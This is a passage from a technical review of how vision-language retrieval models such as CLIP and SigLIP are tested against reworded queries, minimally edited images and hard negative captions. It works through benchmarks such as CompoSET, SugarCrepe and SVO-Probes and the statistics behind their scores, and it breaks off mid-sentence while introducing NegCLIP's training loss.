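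Instability is also a limited measure, because it doesn't show whether the results got worse. Among a million frames, many will fit a query about equally well, so a slight change in scores can replace one good frame with another. Some of the edits also change the meaning. Reducing a sentence about a man chasing a dog along a beach to "man", "dog" and "beach" removes information, and a model should react to that.

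No model was best at everything. A model that uses Llama 3, a large language model, as its text encoder did best on paraphrases but poorly on queries cut down to a few words. That model and one trained to withstand altered characters were the most stable under lexical edits.

Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues (2025), in *PRSM*, found a similar difference between superficial and thorough rewording. They gave CLIP queries about people, such as "a photo of a young female academic", and counted how many of the first 100 images stayed the same. Changing "an image of" to "a picture of" kept 89 percent of them, and a paraphrase of the whole query kept 64 percent. Synonyms for the words describing the person kept between 63 and 74 percent, although, as Schlegel and colleagues note, not every synonym means exactly the same. (They also report almost no correlation between the full rankings, but this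 is hard to reconcile with such large overlaps, so the overlaps are the safer evidence.)

### Typos, synonyms and scrambled sentences

Hendriksen and colleagues tested whether edited queries bring worse results. They used captions from MS-COCO and Flickr30K as queries, so the correct image for each query was known, and included versions of both collections with more detailed captions. They made 13 kinds of edit and tested four dual encoders: CLIP, ALIGN, AltCLIP (a multilingual version of CLIP) and GroupViT, which groups parts of the image into regions. Five of the edits shuffle words in different ways. The others introduce typos, substitute synonyms, or add a statement that is always true and unrelated to the picture.

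The table shows the change in recall from text to image on Flickr30K, calculated from the sum of R@1, R@5 and R@10.

| Edit | ALIGN | AltCLIP | CLIP | GroupViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All words shuffled | −25.7% | −21.6% | −36.1% | −10.8% |
| Groups of three words shuffled | −10.4% | −7.8% | −15.9% | −1.5% |
| Typos | −5.6% | −9.0% | −18.7% | −11.2% |
| Synonyms | −2.6% | −4.2% | −6.5% | −7.2% |
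| Irrelevant true statement | −3.6% | +1.2% | −2.3% | −0.3% |

In 13 of Hendriksen and colleagues' 16 combinations of model and collection, irrelevant statements did less harm than synonyms, although the paper describes synonyms as the mildest edit. Synonyms still reduced these models' recall only slightly, whereas paraphrases and synonyms changed Tran and Rossetto's rankings a great deal. The two results are compatible because hundreds of images can change places further down the list while the correct one stays near the top. Flickr30K's gallery is also far smaller than a million video frames.

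Typos are the clearest case of oversensitivity here, because a reader would usually understand the query anyway. When a typo turned "motorcycles" into "omtorcycles", the correct image lost first place, but when another turned "couple" into "coupel", the correct image moved up to first place. Any disturbance can reverse the order of two images with almost the same score, so such improvements don't mean that the typo helped the model understand the query. Averaged over a whole collection, recall rose in only three cases. Two were small gains from irrelevant statements. The third, a 10 percent gain for CLIP with synonyms on the detailed Flickr30K captions, may be an error, since no other model gained from synonyms.

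The losses from shuffling contradict Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who found that most models lost little recall when all the captions were scrambled. Hendriksen and colleagues tested partly different models, without further training on the collections, and this may account for some of the difference. (Their figures for CLIP on MS-COCO are best left aside, because partial shuffling appears to do more harm there than shuffling every word.)

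But a model can respond to word order without encoding what it means. A scrambled caption is unlike anything in the training data, so its vector may move away from the matching image's. "The grass is eating the horse" is a normal English sentence with the same words as the true caption, so its vector may hardly move. Such a model would lose recall on scrambled queries and still fail ARO's test of who is eating what. This explanation fits the finding that shuffling groups of three words does much less harm than shuffling every word, since the groups preserve many ordinary phrases.

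### How one model can have both faults

SugarCrepe++ also has a text-only version. A text encoder passes if the vectors of the two correct captions are closer to each other than either is to the false caption's. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. In Pham and colleagues' tests, CLIP ViT-B/32 passes 60.5 percent of the cases with a replaced word, but only 27.4 percent of those with swapped words. In the swap cases, the false caption rearranges the words of one correct caption, while the other correct caption expresses the same meaning in different words. CLIP's text vectors therefore reflect wording more than meaning in most swap cases. Either the swap moves the vector too little (insensitivity), the rewording moves it too much (oversensitivity), or both.

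The simple model that adds up the contributions of single words can show how this happens. For a photograph of a white toilet, one of the objects in the hard-positive study, "white" might contribute 0.030 to the score, "orange" 0.022 and "ivory" 0.015, perhaps because "ivory" seldom occurs in captions of bathrooms. The model would then be insensitive to replacing "white" with "orange", which makes the caption false but lowers the score by only 0.008. It would be oversensitive to replacing "white" with "ivory", which lowers the score by 0.015 even though the caption stays true, or nearly so.

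Making such a model more sensitive overall would not help. If every contribution were ten times as large, the false caption would lose 0.08 and the true one 0.15, so "orange" would still rank above "ivory". Making the model less sensitive would not change the order either. The model improves only if it becomes more sensitive to changes in meaning relative to changes in wording. A tester can measure that only by making both kinds of edit to the same caption.

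## Can models tell apart images that look almost the same?

The false and reworded captions left the image unchanged, so they cannot show whether a model's image vector reflects a small change in a scene. RoCOCO's mixed images change the picture, but the caption usually stays true. A direct test needs two images that differ in one detail and two captions that name the difference.

In *CompoSET*, Delisle and Perona (2026) built 1,776 items of this kind. In one, a metal tin on a garden cart is red in the original image and blue in the edited one, and the short captions are "a red metal tin" and "a blue metal tin". Each of the 22 dual encoders they tested passed fewer items than random scores would. However, a model can fail an item even when the edit shifts its scores in the right direction.

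### One edit per image

The items come from 80 scenes, with about 22 edits each. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, described the scenes, proposed the edits and wrote the captions, and one of Google's image generators drew the pictures. One of the two researchers checked every item by hand and discarded 511 of 2,287 attempts for problems such as a second object moving. A separate check of 300 image pairs found unintended changes in two.

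Of the 16 types of edit, 12 change a single thing, such as an object's colour, material or position, the number of objects, or what a person is doing. The other four swap colours, materials, positions or roles between two objects or people. After a colour swap, both images and both captions still contain the same colours, so a model has to match each colour to its object. Each item also has short, medium and long captions, with median lengths of 4, 7 and 25 tokens (words or parts of words). The medium caption adds where the tin is, and the long one also describes other parts of the scene.

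In CompoSET, about 8 percent of the pixels differ between the two images on average. In Winoground, an earlier benchmark, the figure is about 97 percent, because it pairs separate photographs and gives them captions with the same words in a different order. The figure is about the same in four other benchmarks with unrelated images. But in What's Up, an earlier test that shows two objects in different arrangements, only 11 percent of the pixels change. CompoSET also has fuller scenes than these tests. An object detector found an average of 21 objects per image, compared with 5 in Winoground.

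### Two images, two captions, four scores

For each item, the model scores both captions with both images:

| | Original caption | Edited caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | a | c |
| Edited image | b | d |

An item passes the image-to-text test if each image scores higher with its own caption than with the other (a > c and d > b). It passes the text-to-image test if each caption scores higher with its own image than with the other (a > b and d > c). The group score counts the items that pass both tests.

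If the four scores are random, a is higher than c half the time, and d is higher than b half the time. These comparisons share no scores, so both hold in 1/2 × 1/2 = 25 percent of cases. The same is true for the text-to-image direction. For the group score, an item must pass in both directions, which happens only if a and d are the two highest scores. The four scores have 4! = 24 equally likely orders, and a and d come first in four of them (two orders for a and d, times two for b and c), so chance is 4/24, or 16.67 percent. This is not 25 percent times 25 percent, because both directions use the same four scores.

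### What a score below chance means

A model that responded to nothing but noise would get about 17 percent, so a lower score must have some other cause. These invented scores illustrate the most likely one:

| | "a red metal tin" | "a blue metal tin" |
|---|---|---|
| Image with the red tin | 0.270 | 0.262 |
| Image with the blue tin | 0.268 | 0.265 |

The red caption scores higher for both images, so the model fails the item. But the caption's lead shrinks from 0.008 to 0.003 when the tin is blue. The scores move in the right direction, but not by enough to overcome the red caption's general advantage.

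Three quantities separate the two effects:

m = (a + d − b − c) / 2

k = (a + b − c − d) / 2

g = (a + c − b − d) / 2

Here m is how strongly the scores favour the right pairing, k is the original caption's general lead over the edited one, and g is the original image's general lead. In the example, m is 0.0025, k is 0.0055 and g is −0.0005. Because a − c = m + k and d − b = m − k, the image-to-text direction passes only if m is larger than the size of k, ignoring k's sign. By the same reasoning, the text-to-image direction passes only if m is larger than the size of g. (With random scores, each of the three is equally likely to be the largest in size, and m is positive half the time, which again gives 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6.)

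A model could therefore have a positive m for every item and still pass none of them. A group score below chance means that k or g often outweighs m, that m is often negative, or both. Only the sign of m shows whether a model prefers the wrong pairing.

In Delisle and Perona's analysis of CLIP ViT-B/32 on What's Up, when the choice is between "on" and "under", CLIP picks the right caption for 92 percent of the images where "on" is correct but only 22 percent of those where "under" is correct. It gets both images of a pair right 15 percent of the time. These figures imply that it practically never gets both wrong, so despite its strong preference for "on", CLIP responds weakly but correctly to the picture. For "in front of" and "behind", the same calculation gives 4 percent of pairs with both right and 13 percent with both wrong, so when CLIP's choice changes between the two images, it more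 often changes in the wrong direction.

They do not measure m on CompoSET. They do report the margin by which an image's score with its own caption exceeds its score with the other, but that margin is a − c, which mixes m with k. A measure that isolates m already exists. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, count an item as correct if the two right pairings together outscore the two wrong ones:

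a + d > b + c

This is the same as requiring m to be positive, and chance is 50 percent. On Winoground, scoring this way raises a version of SigLIP from 10.25 to 67 percent and CLIP ViT-B/16 from 7.25 to 60 percent. The same CLIP scores are nine points below chance by one measure and ten points above it by the other. Zhu and colleagues did not test CompoSET, so the share of its failed items with a positive m is unknown.

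A positive m is of limited use to a search engine. The comparison by Zhu and colleagues relies on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two images, which a search engine doesn't know. If g outweighs m, searches for the red tin and for the blue tin both rank the same picture higher. Some models may also lack the information needed to tell right pairings from wrong ones. *Why is Winoground Hard?* (2022) reports that small classifiers trained on the joint image-text vectors of two older models, UNITER and LXMERT, did barely better than guessing at this task.

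### Results by model and by edit

The 22 group scores range from 4.4 percent for CLIP ViT-B/32 to 13.9 percent for the largest SigLIP 2 model. The SigLIP 2 model's 95 percent interval, which accounts for items that share scenes, is 12.4 to 15.5 percent, entirely below chance.

The statement that all the models are "at or below chance" holds only from image to text, where no model exceeds 25 percent. From text to image, six do, and the best reaches 29.6 percent. Every model does better from text to image, so a caption's tendency to score high with any image seems to be a bigger obstacle than an image's tendency to score high with any caption. The caption's tendency doesn't affect a search for images, because all the images are scored against the same caption.

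The table shows three models' group scores for each type of edit, averaged over the three caption lengths. DreamLIP is a dual encoder trained on detailed descriptions and shorter captions taken from them.

| Edit | CLIP ViT-B/32 | DreamLIP | SigLIP 2, largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour changed | 20.4% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| Action changed | 7.9% | 17.5% | 48.8% |
| Object replaced | 5.9% | 8.3% | 29.7% |
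| Pattern changed | 6.3% | 29.4% | 23.8% |
| Material changed | 1.7% | 12.2% | 13.7% |
| Number changed | 1.7% | 3.3% | 5.3% |
| Object removed | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Position changed | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Colours swapped | 2.2% | 18.6% | 3.5% |
| Positions swapped | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.0% |

All 22 models score above chance when an object changes colour, although the weakest is barely above it, at 17.2 percent. How many models score above chance overall therefore depends on the mix of edits in the benchmark.

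When two objects swap colours, 21 of the 22 models score 5.8 percent or less. A pure bag-of-words model, which ignores which object has which colour, would also score near zero. It would give "a red tin and a blue bottle" and "a blue tin and a red bottle" the same score for any given image. Whichever image scored higher with one caption would then also score higher with the other, and the model would fail every item. The low scores therefore do not establish Delisle and Perona's conclusion that the models systematically prefer the wrong assignment of colours.

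Models may miss changes of position for a similar reason. According to *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026), reversing a relation in a caption barely changes CLIP ViT-B/32's internal representation of it. The cosine similarity between the two versions is 0.992, compared with 0.943 when a colour changes. If two captions have almost the same vector, the model will usually rank the same image first for both.

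Longer captions lower most models' group scores by two to three points. The largest SigLIP 2 model falls from 14.6 percent with short captions to 12.4 with long ones, while DreamLIP stays between 13.1 and 14.2. The loss is small given that the share of tokens that differ between the two captions falls from 38 to 9 percent. But the group score depends only on how m compares with k and g, so it could stay level even if all three shrank together. The effect of length also varies by edit. Averaged over 14 models, the score falls from 35.3 to 30.5 percent for colour changes and from 10.4 to 5.3 for pose changes, but rises from 0.3 to 2.5 for removed objects.

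Difficulty also depends on the scene. Delisle and Perona ranked the scenes by each model's average margin, and 17 of the 80 were in the bottom quarter for at least half of the models. The same type of edit can also be easy in one scene and hard in another, which would not show up in a benchmark with one edit per scene.

### Is the similarity of the images to blame?

Delisle and Perona argue that much of the apparent progress on earlier benchmarks came from images that differed in too many ways. The largest SigLIP 2 model they tested scores 49.5 percent on BiVLC, which pairs separately generated images with altered captions, but only 13.9 percent on CompoSET. Yet all 22 models also score below chance on Winoground, where almost every pixel differs between images, so models can score this low even when the images are not very similar.

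They are not sufficient either. In *VisMin*, Awal, Ahmadi and colleagues (2024) used the same scoring on images with small edits. Delisle and Perona leave this benchmark out of their comparison. For changed objects and attributes, image generators redrew only part of a real MS-COCO photograph, for example replacing a dog on a couch with a doll. The table gives group scores.

| | Object | Attribute | Spatial relation | Number |
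|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 67.5% | 55.1% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 83.3% | 73.1% | 1.8% | 38.4% |
| People | 83.1% | 76.9% | 76.2% | 86.4% |

Dual encoders almost never pass spatial edits on either benchmark. Results for objects and attributes differ sharply between the two, with SigLIP scoring close to human level on VisMin. One likely reason is the size and importance of the edited object. A dog on a couch may be the main subject of its photograph, whereas an edit in CompoSET often concerns one object among twenty. Awal and colleagues also discarded edits that LLaVA, a vision-language model, could not confirm from the image. LLaVA has a CLIP image encoder, so the filter may have removed some of the edits that are hardest for CLIP. CompoSET has no human scores, so it is unclear how many of its items people would pass.

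### Generative models

Delisle and Perona separately tested six models that generate text, using 200 of the items. They do not compare these results directly with those of the dual encoders, because the two kinds of model produce their answers in different ways.

For three models with published weights, the score was the average log-probability of the caption's tokens, given the image. This works better for comparing two captions of one image than for comparing one caption across two images, because a caption's probability also changes with the image for reasons unrelated to how well the caption fits. Qwen2-VL passes 36.5 percent of items from image to text but only 0.5 percent from text to image.

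The other three models, available through their developers' interfaces, had to choose between two captions or two images shown together. Their group scores were 42.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 13.0 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12.0 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The order of the options strongly affected the answers. Gemini Flash picked the right image 76.5 percent of the time when that image came first and 30.0 percent when it came second, so the researchers asked every question in both orders and averaged the results.

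Chance is also different here because each item takes four separate choices, and four independent guesses would all be right 6.25 percent of the time. Gemini Flash and Haiku therefore do about twice as well as guessing, although they score no higher than the best dual encoder. Sonnet scores far above either chance level, but it also wrote the captions, which may have helped it. Delisle and Perona still describe its score as about three times the best dual encoder's, although they otherwise avoid such direct comparisons.

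### Real photographs with similar captions

Real image collections contain few pairs that differ in one detail, but many photographs of similar scenes. Dutta and Kanungo (2026), in *Can Frontier LLMs Match Natively Multimodal Embeddings?*, tested whether models can pick the photograph that matches a caption from 25 candidates. They took 5,000 photographs from Flickr30K with one caption each and used 1,000 of the captions as queries. For each query, the candidates were the matching photograph and the 24 others whose captions a separate text encoder scored as most similar to the query.

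Two of the systems, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Amazon Nova 2, turn texts and images into vectors and rank the photographs by cosine similarity. The language models GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked all 25 photographs, which they received in random order in one prompt. Guessing would succeed in 4 percent of cases. The times are for 1,000 queries and 5,000 images.

| System | R@1 | R@3 | Encoding images | Encoding queries | Ranking |
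|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 80.4% | 92.1% | 12,500 s | 2,000 s | 0.66 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 90.3% | none | none | 9,415 s |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.9% | 91.5% | none | none | 6,100 s |
| Amazon Nova 2 | 67.3% | 84.4% | 10,000 s | 1,800 s | 1.16 s |

The differences between the top three were not statistically significant, but the systems made different mistakes. Gemini Embedding 2 was right and GPT-4.1 wrong on 88 queries, and the reverse was true for 73. Nova 2 was significantly worse than all three, perhaps because Dutta and Kanungo used its general-purpose setting instead of the one for image search.

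Dutta and Kanungo describe ranking with stored vectors as four orders of magnitude faster, but that holds only if the system has already encoded the queries too. Gemini Embedding 2 takes about 2 seconds to encode a new query, while GPT-4.1 takes about 6 seconds to rank 25 photographs and Sonnet takes 9. The advantage grows with the size of the collection, because thousands of images would not fit in one prompt. Dutta and Kanungo measure only time, not price.

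They also acknowledge that choosing the wrong photographs by caption similarity may favour embedding models such as Gemini Embedding 2. The direction of this bias is not obvious, because a text encoder picked the captions it was least able to separate, and other encoders may have trouble with the same ones. A clearer limitation is that photographs with similar captions can look very different. Some captions also fit several of the 25 photographs, so even a perfect system might not reach 100 percent.

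An R@1 of 80 percent here is consistent with the low scores on CompoSET. Two photographs of people playing football may differ in number of players, shirt colour, background and camera angle, and any difference that the caption reflects can help the model identify the right one. A CompoSET item has only one such difference, and the model must get four comparisons right. The two studies also have no embedding model in common.

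### What edited and blended images can each show

A controlled edit changes an image so that its original caption is false, and the new image gets a caption that is true. If a model then ranks the images wrongly, it has misjudged their content, and the tester knows which detail was involved. A wrong ranking of blended images doesn't show this, because the original caption usually still fits them.

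Blended images have other advantages. RoCOCO adds them to a gallery of thousands of photographs, so a tester can see whether an altered image reaches the top of a realistic search. CompoSET compares only two images at a time. Blending also works on any real photograph, and the tester can vary its strength in steps. CompoSET's images all come from one generator, and its edits have no common scale, so it is unclear whether turning a tin blue is a larger change than moving it.

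Blending could also show whether the image encoder is too sensitive to small changes. CompoSET cannot test this because all of its edits change the meaning. If a faint blend leaves the caption true but the score drops below those of unrelated photographs, the model is too sensitive. A tester would have to record how far the score falls, since RoCOCO's measures track only which image ranks first.

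## Do failures on edited items predict failures in ordinary search?

In an ordinary search, a model has to find the right item among everything else in the collection, with no near-copy prepared to confuse it. The most similar items may differ from the right one in several ways at once. A model could therefore search well but do badly on tests with edited items, or the reverse.

In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve*, Beňová, Gregor and Šimko (2026) compared the two situations by turning two probes into searches over thousands of items. In a probe, a model chooses between a right item and one or a few prepared wrong ones. For each query, the researchers kept the right items and the scoring the same and changed only the source of the wrong items.

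### From probes to searches

One of the probes, SVO-Probes, tests subjects, verbs and objects. Hendricks and Nematzadeh built it for *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding* (2021). They took combinations of subject, verb and object from web captions and searched Google Images for matching pictures. They kept a picture only if at least two of three people agreed it showed all three parts, and annotators then wrote a sentence for it. Each test item also has a second picture in which one of the three parts is different. The version Beňová and colleagues used has 33,685 items, with 10,978 captions and 13,285 images.

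The other probe is SugarCrepe, which pairs true and false MS-COCO captions. For the search version, Beňová and colleagues used 5,000 MS-COCO images and their 24,789 distinct captions. SugarCrepe has no prepared wrong images, so search can be compared with prepared items only when the query is an image.

The six models tested are CLIP, FLAVA, SigLIP 2, BLIP-2 without its reranking step, and two models based on Qwen, a family of vision-language models. In the original two-way choice, CLIP chooses correctly 82.0 percent of the time on SVO-Probes and 79.2 percent on SugarCrepe. Qwen3-VL-Embed, the best of the six, reaches 90.8 and 87.6 percent.

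Next, they drew 100 caption-image pairs at random from each benchmark, used every caption and every image as a query, and collected each model's first ten results. People judged the results on SVO-Probes. On MS-COCO the judge was o3, a language model from OpenAI. This gave them wrong items that a real search had brought up, and for each query they calculated

accuracy = (wrong items scoring below the best right item) / (all wrong items)

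They did this for the prepared wrong items, ten random items, wrong results that only other models had retrieved, and the model's own wrong results.

### Prepared and retrieved wrong items

For image queries, the table gives the percentage of wrong captions that scored below the highest-scoring correct caption. "Others" covers wrong captions that only other models retrieved, and "all" also includes those the model retrieved itself.

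| Model | SVO-Probes, prepared | SVO-Probes, others | SVO-Probes, all | SugarCrepe, prepared | MS-COCO, others | MS-COCO, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 87.8 | 76.8 | 61.5 | 93.8 | 97.4 | 90.3 |
| BLIP-2 | 93.1 | 85.2 | 76.6 | 91.2 | 98.4 | 88.8 |
| FLAVA | 85.2 | 79.0 | 61.7 | 96.4 | 99.7 | 93.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 94.6 | 87.8 | 81.0 | 94.6 | 99.2 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, adapted | 93.0 | 84.2 | 74.9 | 97.8 | 98.0 | 92.8 |
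| Qwen3-VL-Embed | 95.7 | 88.0 | 81.4 | 94.7 | 99.8 | 98.1 |

On SVO-Probes, the prepared items were easier for all six models in both directions, by 6 to 11 points. (The abstract gives 85 percent for prepared items and 77 percent for retrieved ones. The detailed results average about 91 and 82, but the gap is much the same.)

The way the items were selected makes this result more convincing. Items that only other models retrieved are outside a model's own top ten, so they can beat the right item only when the right item is also outside the top ten. The right item was outside the top ten for 40 to 72 of the 100 queries, depending on the model and direction. On those queries, it beat 79 to 91 percent of the prepared items but only 63 to 74 percent of the retrieved ones.

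Faulty judgements don't explain the gap either. When Beňová and colleagues kept only the retrieved items that all three human judges had rejected, the gap for image queries was still 4 to 8 points, although it was not statistically significant for two models. CLIP, FLAVA and SigLIP 2 normally use cosine similarity, which divides the vectors by their lengths, but the team had skipped this division on SVO-Probes. Including it improved these models' search results for image queries but left a gap of 6 to 11 points.

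On SugarCrepe, by contrast, the models do better on retrieved captions than on prepared ones, but this may be because of how the retrieved captions were selected. The right caption is in the top ten for 78 to 95 percent of image queries, so captions from outside the top ten can seldom beat it. When the models' own wrong results are included, four of the six models do worse on retrieved captions than on prepared ones, though the difference is significant for only one. Including them biases the comparison the other way, because a model's own wrong results are captions that it scored highly. SugarCrepe's captions are probably about as hard as the ones a search brings up.

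Ordinary search is hard partly because the right item has many rivals. On SVO-Probes, ten wrong items retrieved by other models displaced the right item as often as 209 to 431 random ones did, leaving it first for 41 to 74 percent of queries. If each random item independently had a 1 percent chance of beating the right one, roughly the average here, the right item would rank first against 300 of them only 5 percent of the time. The errors must therefore be concentrated in certain queries, where many items beat the right one, while other queries are easy however large the collection is.

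### Does passing a probe predict a correct first result?

Beňová and colleagues counted a query as passing the SVO-Probes test if the right item ranked above all of the wrong items prepared for it. Between 65 and 86 percent of queries passed. The first search result was correct for 52 to 91 percent of the queries that passed and 53 to 86 percent of those that failed. They found no association between passing the test and getting a correct first result for any model.

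This makes a strong link unlikely, but the sample could easily miss a moderate one because only 14 to 35 queries failed the probe. Suppose 25 out of 100 queries fail, and the first result is correct for 55 percent of these and 75 percent of the others. That 20-point gap would make the probe quite a useful guide. But the standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, so a test would detect the gap less than half the time, and even less often after correcting for the number of models.

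Passing the probe and succeeding in the search also depend on different things. In the probe, a caption has about three prepared wrong images on average, so luck affects whether it passes. The probe also tests one particular right image, while the search counts any correct image, so a caption that fits many pictures may be easy to search for even if the model misjudges one of them.

The probe is more informative about the type of mistake. All six models score lowest on it when the verb changes, and wrong verbs are also the most common fault in their incorrect search results, at 39 to 53 percent. This could be partly because a collection has many pictures with the right subject and object but a different action.

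Comparing how models rank on SVO-Probes and in search gives no clear answer. Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, is 0.60 between the SVO-Probes ranking and the search ranking based on human judgement. With only six models, this agreement could be due to chance. FLAVA and SigLIP 2 both score about 86 percent on SVO-Probes, but when the query is an image, SigLIP 2's first result is correct 78 percent of the time and FLAVA's is correct 62 percent of the time.

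Park and colleagues tested a larger set of 14 models on RoCOCO. Across these models, τ between ordinary image-to-text R@1 and the drop rate with Same-concept captions is about 0.05. The two fine-tuned versions of BLIP have almost the same ordinary R@1, 81.9 and 82.4 percent, but the smaller version loses 27.6 percent of that score and the larger one 14.5 percent. VSRN, one of the weaker models in ordinary search, loses the least. Ordinary search accuracy and the loss when near-copies are added to the gallery are therefore poor predictors of each other.

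A yes-or-no probe can mislead in another way. When BLIP-2's joint network judges whether a picture and caption match, it is right for 63 percent of the SVO-Probes pairs, but it rejects 77 to 87 percent of the search results that people had judged correct. It could still rank items well, since ranking needs no cut-off between yes and no. Early conclusions from SVO-Probes also rested on yes-or-no decisions. *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) attributes the original negative conclusion about verbs to an average accuracy of about 46 percent, which is below chance. The six newer models, which only have to prefer one picture to another, reach 80 to 89 percent on verbs.

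### Correct results that count as errors

The first search result was correct for only 6 to 21 percent of the 100 queries according to the SVO-Probes labels, but for 54 to 90 percent according to human judgement. Most captions have only one labelled image, though many other pictures in the collection may fit equally well, so the labels greatly understate how accurately the models search.

MS-COCO also leaves many correct matches unlabeled. For *ECCV Caption* (2022), Chun, Kim and colleagues collected the top five matches from each of five models, including CLIP and VSRN, for about 1,300 image queries and 1,300 caption queries. Almost a thousand crowd workers checked 43,200 of these pairs and accepted about half. After adding labels from an earlier project, the researchers had an average of 17.9 correct captions per image, compared with 5 in MS-COCO, and 8.5 correct images per caption, compared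 with 1.

With these labels, CLIP ViT-L/14's R@1, averaged over both directions, is 72.2 percent instead of 46.4, and BLIP's is 91.0 instead of 73.1. The order of the models changes more when the measure includes results beyond the first. Chun and colleagues recommend mAP@R, which covers the first R results for a query with R correct items and is higher when the correct ones appear earlier. On this measure, VSE∞ (42.4) and VSRN (42.3) are slightly ahead of BLIP (40.5), which has the best R@1. VSRN may have an advantage because it was one of the five models that proposed candidates, and a correct item that none of them proposed could still lack a label.

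How often labels are missing depends on the collection. A human audit of 120 top results in *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark of expert-level searches, found missing labels for only 2.5 percent on its knowledge tasks. Missing labels also don't always change which method scores better. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) rescored a new search method on MS-COCO with the added labels, and the method still beat the baseline.

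RoCOCO can also count correct results as errors, since some altered captions may still be true of their own photographs. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a table set for a Thanksgiving dinner becomes one set for a Christmas dinner, and a picture of a table may not show which holiday it is. A replacement can also make a caption true of a different photograph. If "a dog on a couch" becomes "a cat on a couch" and another test image shows a cat on a couch, a model may rank the altered caption first for that image, and RSMS counts that correct result as a failure.

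Park and colleagues do not report having people check that the altered captions are false, so nobody knows how many still describe the image correctly. Such captions are unlikely to explain most of the fall in recall, because a random word seldom produces a true caption and, for most of the models, recall drops more with random words than with words from the same concept group. The Same-concept figures are the least certain. Having people compare a sample of the altered captions that ranked first with their query images would show how far to trust these figures.

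### Wrong captions that need no picture

A badly made false caption causes the opposite problem, because a model can reject it without using the image. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two models that take only text as input: Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. On 9 of 10 tasks from earlier benchmarks, these models outperformed the best of 17 CLIP models. Those tasks included implausible false captions generated by rules, such as "Two adult bears play fight in the soda".

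They built SugarCrepe in three stages to prevent this. ChatGPT wrote false captions that had to be fluent and make sense. People then compared them with the images and removed any that were still true. For example, changing "child" to "girl" in a caption about a man and a child on a sofa may leave it correct. The last stage balanced the two text-only models' preferences. For each item, Hsieh and colleagues calculated

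g = M(true caption) − M(false caption)

where M is the score from Vera or the grammar checker. The two values of g place the item on a grid, and each cell has a mirror image on the opposite side of zero. By discarding items at random from the fuller cell of each pair, they ensured that the false caption looked better as often as the true one. Vera and the grammar checker then scored between 49 and 50 percent on every part of the test, while people scored 97 to 100.

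The balancing removed only the clues that those two models could detect. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) examined 17 benchmarks and found that other text-only methods still did well on many, including SugarCrepe. The strongest method was a captioning model fine-tuned on MS-COCO and tested without images.

| Edit in SugarCrepe | CLIP ViT-B/32 | Captioning model without the image |
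|---|---|---|
| Object added | 77.2% | 97.8% |
| Attribute added | 68.2% | 99.3% |
| Object replaced | 90.9% | 71.6% |
| Attribute replaced | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Relation replaced | 69.2% | 81.6% |
| Objects swapped | 61.4% | 74.4% |
| Attributes swapped | 64.0% | 78.4% |

The captioning model averages about 84 percent, weighted by the number of items of each type. That is higher than the 79.2 percent Beňová and colleagues report for a larger CLIP model, and a little below Qwen3-VL-Embed's 87.6 percent.

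Length is still a clue, because adding a detail makes the false caption longer. A language model's total log-probability for a sentence falls with every extra word, and choosing the caption with the higher total was right for 92 to 94 percent of the added details. When the choice was based on the average per word instead, accuracy fell to 52 percent for attributes and 16 percent for objects. Fine-tuning the captioning model on MS-COCO captions raised its average score by about three points, so familiarity with that dataset is another clue.

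Because a text-only model can do well on SugarCrepe, a higher score could come from better predicting what people write rather than from comparing the caption more closely with the picture. The text-only model's success doesn't show that CLIP uses the same clues. If CLIP fully exploited them, it would get nearly all the added-object items right instead of 77 percent. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking true and false captions from the same source, adding more of both, and requiring models to match several images and captions at once, as Winoground's group score does. A text-only model would fail every such item because it would give a caption the same score with either image.

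### Search engines and open collections

A large drop on RoCOCO has little effect on a search engine if near-copies are rare. The base version of BLIP, fine-tuned on MS-COCO, loses 22.6 points of R@1 when every caption has a Same-concept copy. If only one photograph in 1,000 had such copies among the captions, the average loss would be roughly 0.02 points. None of these studies counts how many near-copies real collections contain, and that number matters more for ordinary search than the exact drop rate.

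For such an engine, the most useful test is to judge the first results it returns for a sample of its own queries. Language models can reduce the cost. Beňová and colleagues paid about six dollars for o3 to judge more than 6,500 MS-COCO pairs. On SVO-Probes, o3's agreement with individual human judges, corrected for chance, was 0.57 to 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.64 to 0.68 between the human judges. But in a check of 24 MS-COCO queries, o3 missed a third of the pairs that the human expert accepted. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses a model as judge, to test queries containing words such as "not" on 25,000 images, because automatic labels had missed too many correct images.

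Where anyone can upload items, the average over all queries is the wrong measure because an attacker needs near-copies of only one item and can choose which. With BLIP's base version, a copy with 10 percent of another picture blended in ranked first for 40 percent of caption queries. An attacker who could test many edits on the model would probably do better.

Such an attacker could also skip near-copies and look for unrelated items that the model scores too highly. In the SVO-Probes searches, the right item beat only 19 to 46 percent of a model's own wrong results. Beňová and colleagues rightly treat this figure as circular, because they selected the wrong results for their high scores, but an attacker would select items in the same way.

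## Can training make models notice small changes?

Where anyone can upload near-copies, the lasting remedy would be a model that ranks them below the originals. Most attempts to train such a model add edited captions to the training data and treat them as wrong. Besides rejecting false edits, the model must accept harmless rewordings and still find the right items in ordinary searches. A gain on false captions alone therefore proves little. DAC-LLM, for example, did no better than chance once a synonym replaced a word of the true caption.

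### False captions in the loss

Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who built ARO, also trained NegCLIP, the model with which most later methods are compared. For every caption in a batch, NegCLIP's training adds a false copy made by swapping words such as nouns or adjectives. In Kargi and colleagues' notation, the image-to-text half of the loss becomes

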